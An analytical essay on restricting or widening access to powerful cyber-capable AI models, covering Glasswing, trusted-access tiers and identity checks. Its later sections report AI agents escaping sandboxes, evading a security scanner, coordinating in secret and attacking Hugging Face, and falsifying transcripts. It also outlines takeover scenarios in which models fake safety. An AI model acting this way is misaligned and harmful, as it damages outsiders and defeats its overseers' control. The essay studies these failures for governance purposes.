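In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an *adaptation buffer*. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

The buffer exists because the cost of a given capability falls quickly. The first model that can break into a well-defended network may need one of the world's largest computing clusters, but later developers can match it for much less. Toner thinks a capable home computer is often enough within a couple of years. Preventing a given capability from spreading therefore gets harder every year. Toner compares this to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where each new bomb design needs less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land.

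Toner sees this as a reason to restrict access briefly and a reason not to try to restrict it forever. A developer can lengthen the buffer by delaying release. Better forecasts also lengthen it, because defenders can start work before the capability arrives. Defenders could use the time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best models into security software, and plan for recovery after a large attack. Many useful preparations, such as stockpiling protective equipment in case of a pandemic, don't involve AI.

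Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which systems people build and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short or the preparations too difficult. Glasswing is a good test of this, because in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

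By 22 May the project's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, which is the project's best-known result. Outsiders can't check how many of these the partners have fixed, because most are in the partners' own products. Mozilla reported finding and fixing 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Cloudflare found 2,000, of which 400 were serious. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with over five times its usual number of patches, which suggests that large partners were acting on what they found.

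The data on open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself, is much better. By late May its reviewers, mostly outside firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 such flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75.

By November the totals had grown a great deal. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives the following counts for flaws of every severity.

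| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported. Anthropic reported 3,225 of the flaws without an outside review, so some of those may not be real.

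VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes and calls the result a staggering failure. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck's count is lower because it used the entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as "fixed", whereas the dashboard counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report. The dashboard's higher figure is therefore the better measure of repairs, though it doesn't show how many users have installed the fixes.

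Both figures are small compared with the backlog. If all 629 fixes date from the seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers fixed about 90 flaws a month. At that rate, the other 4,458 reported flaws would take about four years to fix, far longer than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic expected to have. This projection is rough, because many reports were recent and maintainers will decide that some flaws aren't worth fixing. But maintainers would still have to work several times faster to clear the backlog in that time.

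The bottleneck is the people who handle vulnerability reports. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. In May, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received five "confirmed" findings, and hours of checking reduced them to one low-severity flaw. Of 34 later reports that curl made public, VulnCheck found that the project had judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities, rated six low severity, and not yet decided on nine.

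This experience seems inconsistent with Anthropic's dashboard, on which 94.2% of reviewed findings are real. The two measures differ because Anthropic counts a finding as real even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. The curl reports are also a small sample from one project. Still, each weak report takes time a maintainer could have spent on a dangerous flaw, so a large enough number of findings could leave software less secure.

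In three weeks, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws through Anthropic's code-scanning product. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to the fact that these businesses were fixing their own code. Glasswing's commercial partners also fix their own code, so they have probably repaired much more than the open-source figures suggest. But the 2,100 patches also show that defenders can do a lot with a public model, which weakens the case for giving a select group a stronger one first.

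Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) covers Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working exploits, leaving users less time to update. Restriction probably helps here, because users have longer to install each fix while few people have the model that is best at writing exploits.

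Glasswing supports the premise about delay for software whose owners have the staff to fix it. It supports the premise much less for open-source software, where a longer restriction would help little without more people to review and repair the code.

### Keeping access limited

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and had used it regularly since. One of them worked for an outside contractor and had credentials that helped the group get in. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

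The source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems or affected its own. The consequences appear to have been minor, but only because of who the users were, and a group with worse intentions could have had access to the model for two weeks.

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. If 3,000 people can use a model and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is 95%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but a leak through one contractor is weak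 evidence for that.

The argument for restriction still holds after a partial leak. A few intruders can attack far fewer targets than millions of customers could, and the developer can cut them off by closing their accounts, which would not work if they had stolen the weights. The premise should be that access can stay narrow enough to reduce harm, and Glasswing probably met that standard. The same level of restriction would not keep out a foreign intelligence service, which needs only one way in and would try much harder than a group of hobbyists.

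Restricted access is harder to secure as it expands. When Anthropic went from about 50 partners to about 200, it helped more defenders but also gave many more people credentials that an attacker could steal. Access can also spread without a leak if a rival builds an equally capable model.

### GPT-5.6 and restriction by government

Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI gave officials the names of proposed customers, the officials gave feedback, and only customers they had cleared could use the model from 26 June.

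The case for restricting GPT-5.6 was weaker than it had been for Mythos Preview. OpenAI said that Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, had found the beginnings of an exploit in tests on Firefox and Chrome but had not produced a working one. The company therefore rated Sol below the Critical threshold. OpenAI had also used 700,000 hours of processor time to attack its own systems and find weaknesses, and planned two more weeks of testing by people before the general launch.

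The White House cleared that launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gave the date as 9 July, 13 days after the restricted release. That was too short for an adaptation buffer to help much, since maintainers took an average of two weeks to fix a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and users then had to install the fix. Any benefit must have come mainly from the extra testing. Two weeks is a modest delay for this, provided that a bad result could have stopped the launch.

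OpenAI agreed to the delay but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them. Critics objected more to how the government made its decisions. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an informal licensing system without consistent rules. The government published no criteria for clearing customers, and companies it turned down had no way to appeal.

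An executive order of 2 June directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers would show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The scheme didn't yet exist when OpenAI was ready to launch. That helps explain why the process was improvised, but not why officials needed to approve individual customers, a much more intrusive power than testing a model.

### Who gets access, and who decides

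Every restricted release requires someone to choose the users. Glasswing's launch partners included several of the world's richest companies, which got early access and free usage. Two of the partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so a head start could help them against smaller competitors.

The best defence of this choice is that small businesses benefit when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes software they use. Those fixes do not protect a business from flaws in its own website or from badly configured systems. Lindner expects AI-assisted attacks to hit smaller companies disproportionately, because they may not be able to keep up. About 200 organisations had the most advanced tools, though Anthropic itself wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need them.

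Anthropic later shared some of the benefit more widely. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that, from August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive the results without using the model directly. Anthropic also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security. The scanning service reaches many more defenders while making the model harder to misuse. It will most help companies that have engineers to act on the results, and many small companies don't.

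The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that restriction concentrates control over AI in a few companies and US agencies and draws money and attention away from making systems resilient. As evidence of neglect, it cites the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the budget of the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The cut would weaken defenders, but there is little evidence that restricting AI models caused it, and Glasswing brought new money into security work.

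The argument about power is stronger. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June, other countries learned that they could lose access to American models at any time, and the Stimson Center expects some of them to turn to Chinese models. Officials could also use access rules to punish a company they dislike. Still, the Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos Preview, a position close to Toner's.

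Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* raises the same concern about concentrated power but draws a nearly opposite conclusion. It calls Anthropic's decision reasonable but objects that no US authority could have required it, so the next company to build such a model might release it. Just Security therefore wants regulators to be able to test a model and pause its release if it crosses a danger threshold set in law. This would answer the complaint about secret criteria, but it would also give officials a permanent power over what the public can use.

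The harm from that power depends on how long and how strictly officials use it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation. That effort was somewhat enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium. A permanent ban on an AI capability would have no such bottleneck once the capability became cheap. A pause of a few months, with published criteria and a fixed end date, would need far less enforcement and give officials fewer chances to abuse their power.

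Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for work like Glasswing. In October it instead began moving the project's members into its own expanded verification programme, which has three levels of access. Any security team can now apply without an invitation, but Anthropic still decides which ones to admit.

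## The argument for wide access with checks on users

A week after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners, OpenAI responded to similar risks by planning to open its security tools to thousands of people who verified their identity. According to Axios, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

The argument for wide access is that use reveals harms that testing misses, and that defence improves as more people have the tools. To limit misuse, controls must be able to tell legitimate users from attackers, and the developer must be able to correct its mistakes by updating its safeguards or revoking access. If those controls and corrections fail, attackers get the same help as everyone else.

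### Learning from use

OpenAI calls its approach *iterative deployment*. A developer releases a model with safeguards, watches how people use it, and applies what it learns to the safeguards and to the next, more capable model. The staged release of GPT-2 was an early form of this. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains, "We learn the most by putting these systems into the world carefully". The company applied this approach to hacking, starting safety training specific to it with GPT-5.2 and adding safeguards with GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4.

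Wide deployment can reveal failures that tests miss, mainly because users run far more sessions than testers do. Suppose a safeguard fails once in 100,000 sessions. A tester who runs 10,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one failure, while a million sessions with real users would contain about ten. Real users also ask for things that testers never thought of.

In 2026, though, much of what developers reported learning from use was that their safeguards were too strict. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic's August update to the model's biology classifier was meant to reduce false positives. OpenAI made its security models more permissive after partners ran into refusals. This would be expected, because users complain about being wrongly blocked but don't report misuse they got away with.

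Developers sometimes find misuse this way. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, published by Anthropic in September, of scientists using Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. No test before release could have found these scientists. But a developer can also learn a lot without releasing a model, and some of the year's most serious failures were discovered during OpenAI's internal use.

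The main objection to iterative deployment is that the ten failures in the example harm real people. What developers learn may justify the harm if each failure helps someone write a slightly better scam email, but no later update can undo a failure that helps someone make a pathogen. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Releasing that ability without safeguards to find out who uses it would be reckless.

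A developer can still learn from use if it starts with strict safeguards and loosens them over time, as Anthropic did with biology. Most of its early mistakes will be blocking harmless requests, which it can reverse. It learns less about what attackers would do with the blocked abilities, so it has to learn that from tests.

### More defenders with better tools

Defence involves more than finding flaws and fixing them. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how different groups of defenders could use the models. Researchers find a flaw and help write a patch. Companies that check software components keep the vulnerable version out of new products. Monitoring companies look for signs that someone is exploiting the flaw, and network providers block likely attacks while users wait for the patch.

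A good reason to give the tools to many kinds of organisation is that a network provider can protect its customers from an attack before an overworked maintainer has fixed the flaw. This partly avoids the bottleneck that slowed Project Glasswing.

By mid-April, OpenAI's tool Codex Security, which monitors code and proposes fixes, had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The company's free scanning programme had reached over 1,000 open-source projects. These are OpenAI's own figures, and "contributed to" could mean anything from finding a flaw to checking someone else's patch. The figures also cover only defenders' gains, so they don't show whether attackers gained more.

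Wider access could slow some repairs, because thousands of new users would add to the reports that open-source maintainers already struggle to check. According to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, OpenAI is helping to fund Patch the Planet, a project that helps maintainers manage and fix flaws that AI tools find. Supporting maintainers this way seems at least as important as giving more people the scanner.

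Attackers can use the same tools, but some functions help them less than others. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for an attack on a published flaw. The standard GPT-5.5 can decline and offer instead to write a program that finds vulnerable versions, rules for detecting an attack, or instructions for fixing the flaw. These are much more useful to a defender than to a criminal.

Finding new flaws is harder to divide in this way. In September Anthropic began letting every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, while keeping other safeguards in place. Attackers can also search open-source software, so the policy helps defence only if the code's owners find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. The case for wide access is strongest for patching, detection and repair, and weakest for writing working attacks, where checks on users matter most.

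### How trusted access works

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes checking the topic and the user separately, because the text of a request rarely proves who is asking or why. A classifier sorts the model's answer into a category such as advanced virology, and the system checks whether the user has the credentials for it. If not, the system refuses and lists the credentials needed. When the category is uncertain, the model continues, but the system keeps a more detailed record for later review. Splitting a forbidden question about viruses into several ordinary technical ones does not avoid the check as long as the pieces still fall into the category. Wybitul has not tested the scheme and accepts that it would raise problems of privacy, unequal access and false positives.

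*Trusted access* schemes put a similar idea into practice by giving verified users capabilities that are blocked for everyone else. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, individuals verify their identity with a photo of a government document, which the company Persona processes. Teams that wanted more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

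In April OpenAI added more levels of access and gave users at the highest level a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. It can analyse compiled software without the source code, which helps defenders study malware. By May there were three levels, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure.

| Level | Intended users | Response in OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | Declines to write an attack on a published flaw and offers defensive help |
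| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Writes the attack for a test environment, but won't run it against a live server |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A small group with stronger verification, for work such as authorised break-in tests | Writes a program to attack the live server and tries it on a practice copy |

The request to attack the live server gives its address but no evidence that the user has permission. GPT-5.5-Cyber helps anyway, so the safety of the answer depends on how well OpenAI chose its users and on its other controls over their accounts. OpenAI acknowledges that expanding access responsibly will require more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether they have authorisation.

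OpenAI says it still blocks approved users from stealing credentials, hiding from detection, keeping access to a hacked system, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems. Its usage rules still apply, and it still monitors for misuse. It may restrict the most permissive models for customers whose data it doesn't store and for those who use the models through another company's platform, because it can see less of what they do.

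OpenAI designed the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, with little extra hacking ability. After an update, it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. An attacker who jailbreaks the public model therefore gets most of the same ability without passing an identity check, so checks on users can't make up for weak classifiers on the public version.

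It is unclear how many of the planned thousands have joined, since neither OpenAI's April nor its May announcement gives a figure. OpenAI expected reviews to take time.

### Verified access in the life sciences

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets researchers apply to use its models with adjusted safeguards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists the program beside an equivalent for cybersecurity. Many professional biologists need something like this because the August update to Fable's classifier did little for them.

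Anthropic had already been making exceptions to its earlier weapons classifiers by hand. It gave some users unfiltered answers after examining whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they complied with Anthropic's policies and how well they protected information. This review covers much more than a person's identity, but it is slow, and a company couldn't easily do it for every laboratory in the world.

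OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. Checking the institution makes more sense in biology than in most security work, because an honest scientist in a badly run laboratory can still cause an accident. Biological harm is also harder to undo, so it is reasonable to set a higher standard for biology than for hacking tools.

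### The value of a flag on a verified user

As the earlier base-rate example showed, most flags are wrong when harmful use is rare. Verifying users changes the base rate. Suppose 10,100 people ask for security work that the public model blocks, and 100 of them are attackers. A check approves 90% of the honest applicants and 5% of the attackers. In any group, a monitor would flag 99% of the attackers and 1% of the honest users.

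| Group | Honest users | Attackers | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who asks | 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Approved | 9,000 | 5 | 5 | 90 | 5% |
| Not approved | 1,000 | 95 | 94 | 10 | 90% |

If the company gave the tools to everyone who asked, it would help 100 defenders for each attacker. The check raises that to 1,800. This ratio is a fairer measure of what verification achieves than the number of attackers who get in, because blocking everybody would keep out every attacker but help no defenders.

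The check also makes a flag on an approved user much weaker evidence. Half the flags are correct among all applicants, but only about one in twenty is correct among approved users. A company that automatically suspended every flagged approved user would shut out 18 honest people for each attacker. It should first ask the person for an explanation, which is easier when it already knows who they are and where they work. It should respond more quickly to a flag on someone who failed the check.

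Anthropic's policy is consistent with this in one respect, since it states that a block doesn't by itself mean a user has broken the rules.

The benefit depends on how well the check works. If half of the attackers could pass with forged documents or a front company, the approved group would contain 50 attackers, with only 180 defenders for each one. That is less than twice the ratio without a check. But some attackers won't apply if they have to show identification, which would improve the ratio.

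### Stolen accounts, insiders and independent researchers

An identity check doesn't stop someone from using a stolen account, because the check was done on the account's owner. The leak of Mythos Preview through a contractor's credentials shows that this can happen early. Since 1 June, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive models to have a login that resists phishing. Such a login, typically a passkey or a small hardware device, prevents a fake website from collecting a password that works on the real one. Organisations can instead attest that their own login system has this protection, so OpenAI relies partly on their word.

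Better logins won't stop someone who has taken over a computer where the user is already logged in. The developer then has to notice that the account is behaving differently, for example by attacking systems in a new country at night. Stored traffic is useful for this, which is an argument for limiting the most permissive models where the developer can't see any traffic.

A malicious insider at an approved firm is harder to catch, because verification confirms who a person is but gives only indirect evidence of what they intend. The insider's name, employer and job are all genuine, and the job may even explain why they ask dangerous questions. The five scientists' cases illustrate the problem, since scientific training is a reason to trust someone with virology but is also what would let them act on a harmful answer.

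Limits on the task help more here. A company could restrict an approved team to a list of systems it has permission to test, and require a second employee to approve any attack on a live one. OpenAI calls the general idea "approved-use scoping" and expects to broaden access as scoping improves. Insiders become a greater risk as the scope grows. Under OpenAI's Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, security vendors can use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in the services they sell. This brings the tools to small businesses that would never apply for access themselves, but a dishonest employee of one vendor might then reach the systems of many customers.

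The check can also exclude people who should have access. In cybersecurity, an independent researcher can join Trusted Access with a government document, although the highest level has so far gone to a limited set of vetted applicants. In the life sciences, the same researcher would not qualify for OpenAI's institutional programme. Wybitul's initial scheme would also exclude them, since it requires an organisation's email address and confirmation from the organisation's representative.

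The people excluded this way are among the 1,000 honest people whom the check turned away in the example. OpenAI says it wants "clear, objective criteria" so that it doesn't decide arbitrarily who may defend themselves, but an objective rule can still be unfair to people without the right credentials. For an independent security researcher, a record of responsibly reported flaws would be a better test than a job title. OpenAI already looks for a record of finding and fixing flaws when it awards grants, so it could use a similar test for access. Biology has no equally simple substitute, because the developer also needs to know whether the person has a safe place to work.

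### Updating safeguards and revoking access

Any check will make mistakes, so the argument for wide access also depends on correcting them. A hosted model makes this possible. Anthropic can warn, slow down, suspend or permanently remove a user, and it can change the safeguards for everyone, as it did after the Amazon report in June.

Identity checks make bans harder to evade. Anthropic's rules forbid banned users from returning through another account, but a user can easily ignore that rule when a new account requires only a new email address, rather than a passport that would force them to find a new identity or an accomplice. This may be the most underrated benefit of identity checks, because it applies even when the original check failed to detect the attacker.

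Revoking a user's access, like repairing a classifier, affects only future requests. If a single answer is enough to do serious harm, the company has to decide correctly whether to allow the request before the model answers.

OpenAI's February, April and May announcements include no figures for rejected applications, revoked accounts or misuse by approved users, so it is hard to know how often these schemes have needed correcting. The lack of reported disasters is mildly encouraging, but the schemes are new, and a careful attacker with approved access would try to look like any other customer. The argument for wide access assumes that controls can tell legitimate users from attackers. The method for doing this is plausible, but so far there are hardly any published results to support it.

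### Microsoft's proposal for customer checks

A person banned by one company might continue with another that has weaker checks. Gounder points out that Anthropic blocked the five scientists' conversations voluntarily, and that there were no legal guardrails to prevent such use.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, proposes that governments extend to AI the "know your customer" rules that banks use to identify customers and watch for signs of crime. Microsoft (2023) had already promised to support the idea for AI services. The new proposal is *risk-based*, so the rules would apply to people who want enormous amounts of computing power or elevated access to dangerous capabilities, not to ordinary users.

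Under the proposal, a provider would have to establish who is getting access, who ultimately controls it, and whether later activity points to a stolen account, evasion or serious misuse. Checking who controls the access is meant to catch front companies. A firm with a genuine registration and an honest-looking website might belong to a criminal group, and a check on the employee who signs the contract wouldn't reveal this. Monitoring later activity covers stolen accounts and, to a lesser extent, insiders.

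Microsoft also wants countries to agree on minimum checks, what should trigger a closer look, and how companies can share information with legal protection. Otherwise, attackers would choose the provider or country with the weakest rules. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the design because it sells AI and computing power and could absorb the cost of these checks more easily than a small competitor.

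Sharing information would make a ban much harder to escape, but it would also spread mistakes. In the example above, 95% of the flags on approved users were false. If companies exchanged raw flags, an honest researcher could lose access at all of them because one monitor wrongly flagged their work. Companies should share only cases that a person has investigated, and give the user a way to appeal. Microsoft accepts that even strong safeguards will sometimes fail, and wants governments and companies to strengthen vulnerable systems before the most dangerous capabilities spread.

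## Whether a model kept from the public is safer

Several of the most serious incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 happened during tests and internal research, and the main model in the largest of them had never had a customer. Keeping a dangerous model from the public may therefore be less cautious than it looks, even though the developer doesn't have to tell defenders from attackers.

### The gap between internal and public models

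*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on the blog AI Futures Notes, advises against delaying a model's release unless the developer also slows its development and internal use. Its author worries most about takeover, in which an AI system, or a few people who control one, gains power over everyone else. In simplified form, the path to takeover is a cycle:

1. A company's staff use a new model for AI research before the public has it.
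2. The model helps to build a more capable successor.
3. The company releases the successor. If it has both the desire and the ability to take over, it does. If not, staff use it for research and the cycle starts again.

Testing each model before release is arguably too late, even though the disaster would follow a release, because a successor's goals depend on the model that did the research. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, one company's model, Agent-4, automates AI research and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. Company and government leaders defer to Agent-5 by December 2027, and one of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, long after people have lost the chance to intervene. A model that capable might pass safety tests by pretending to be safe, outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, or escape from the company.

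The author also argues that society needs to see what AI abilities are coming. While a company withholds a model, its staff work with abilities that legislators and most outside researchers have never tried. The public has less time to react, and the company gains power over everyone who has only the older model. A limited release such as Project Glasswing helps, but the author guesses that it lacks most of the benefits of a public release.

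The same delay puts the public further behind as progress speeds up. If some measure of ability doubles every four months, a four-month delay leaves the public with half of what insiders have. If AI research accelerates until the measure doubles every month, the same four-month delay leaves the public with a sixteenth.

The argument is stronger when the model does more of the research. A model that writes code to a researcher's specification has little opportunity to shape its successor's goals, while one that designs the training has a great deal. For models that can nearly automate AI research, the author proposes that companies release them before using them for that research, the reverse of normal practice. A drawback of releasing first is that developers learn about a model's behaviour by using it themselves. The author accepts this but would prefer them to start with lower-stakes work.

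The post also criticises laws triggered by a model's release. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before they release a frontier model. Rules like this could delay public access without restricting internal use. An obvious remedy is to apply similar duties to internal use, and *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) likewise calls for safeguards on risky internal uses of advanced models.

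### Misuse and faster research by rivals

Misuse is one of two costs of early release that the post treats as especially serious. Delaying the first models that could help cause a catastrophe probably reduces the danger in the short term. Over roughly one to five years the effect is less clear, because public use reveals risks and equips more defenders. In the longer term, the post predicts that delay will be harmful, because a society that has fallen behind will handle later technologies badly.

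The answer may also differ by subject. Attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in hacking, but a model can refuse dangerous biology requests with less harm to defenders. A developer could therefore release a model early while blocking most of its help with biology, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

On this reasoning, the author tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released Claude Mythos soon after training it, because it posed little risk of a global catastrophe. That is a very high bar for delaying a release. If a model could help criminals shut down dozens of hospitals, that would be a good reason to wait a few months, even though the harm would fall far short of a global catastrophe.

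The author considers faster AI research elsewhere plausibly the largest drawback of public release. Other developers can use a public model to automate their own work, or train their models on its answers, which is called *distillation*. Both bring dangerous systems closer and shrink the leading company's lead, which it might otherwise use to work on safety. The author guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this drawback, and that safeguards such as Anthropic's limit on Fable's help with building advanced models could reduce it.

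Delaying a release might also lead a company to delay internal use. The author thinks this could justify some delays, but wants people who support a delay for this reason to say so.

### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use, the model often kept looking for a way past a restriction, whereas earlier models had usually stopped.

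In one test, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, a task taken from a public contest. OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published its results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. In another task, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions and deliberately got past a security scanner that had blocked it.

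OpenAI's tests before internal deployment had missed this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of checking each action separately, and can pause the work and alert the user.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and that the ones they missed were all of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine had it not timed out, so the low rating may partly reflect luck. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

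Restriction helped in this case because OpenAI was watching a small number of users and could pause the model without cutting off any customers. But restricting who may use a model doesn't by itself limit what the model can reach. The contest entry ended up on a public website even though no outsider could use the model that produced it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July break-in was a far larger failure of containment. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to measure what several models could do and decide which safeguards they would need. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. The model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI tested it with weaker safeguards than its customers' models had. OpenAI has since deactivated the model, according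 to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They got around the controls that separated them from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked. The program made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents continued even after noting in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task.

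METR's investigation is the best outside evidence, but it had limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and those agents were often unreliable. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale. A monitor that relies on such records could miss what an agent did.

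OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

- **12 May:** An agent leaves the first unauthorised message for other agents during training.
- **Late May:** An OpenAI team sees some of the messages and forbidden internet access.
- **5 July:** The security team begins responding to an outage that the agents caused. Its leaders don't know the significance of the messages, and the tests later resume.
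- **8 July:** Agents rebuild the message board.
- **11 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face's servers.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion.
- **19 July:** A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate, and it begins stopping the tests.

Keeping the model from the public did not protect Hugging Face, because the break-in did not require anyone outside OpenAI to misuse it. The failure was in OpenAI's controls. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says that retrospective tests suggest the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, OpenAI's customers were using its models with stronger safeguards than its own researchers were. Outsiders would need to repeat the tests to confirm this claim, because OpenAI was responsible for the attack and California has since sued the company over it.

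GPT-5.6 Sol offers a partial comparison because OpenAI released it to the public the same week. Some Sol agents in the evaluation copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI later built a simulation with decoys, and Sol without its usual safeguards targeted them in 56% of tests. The public got the same model with controls that OpenAI had left out of its evaluation.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to weaken those controls, because evaluators learn little about how well a model can hack if a classifier blocks every attempt. But the sandbox is then the only protection for outsiders, so it should be stronger than one for ordinary use.

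### Other tests with safeguards turned off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar failure later in July, when it tested seven models on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. They occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). These percentages aren't reliable estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and files that earlier ones had left behind.

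AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access to measure the models' full ability. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it appear that the agent could not succeed without leaving the intended task, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI had no real-time monitor on the test. Its general security system detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The attempt to insert malicious code had failed because a human maintainer rejected the code.

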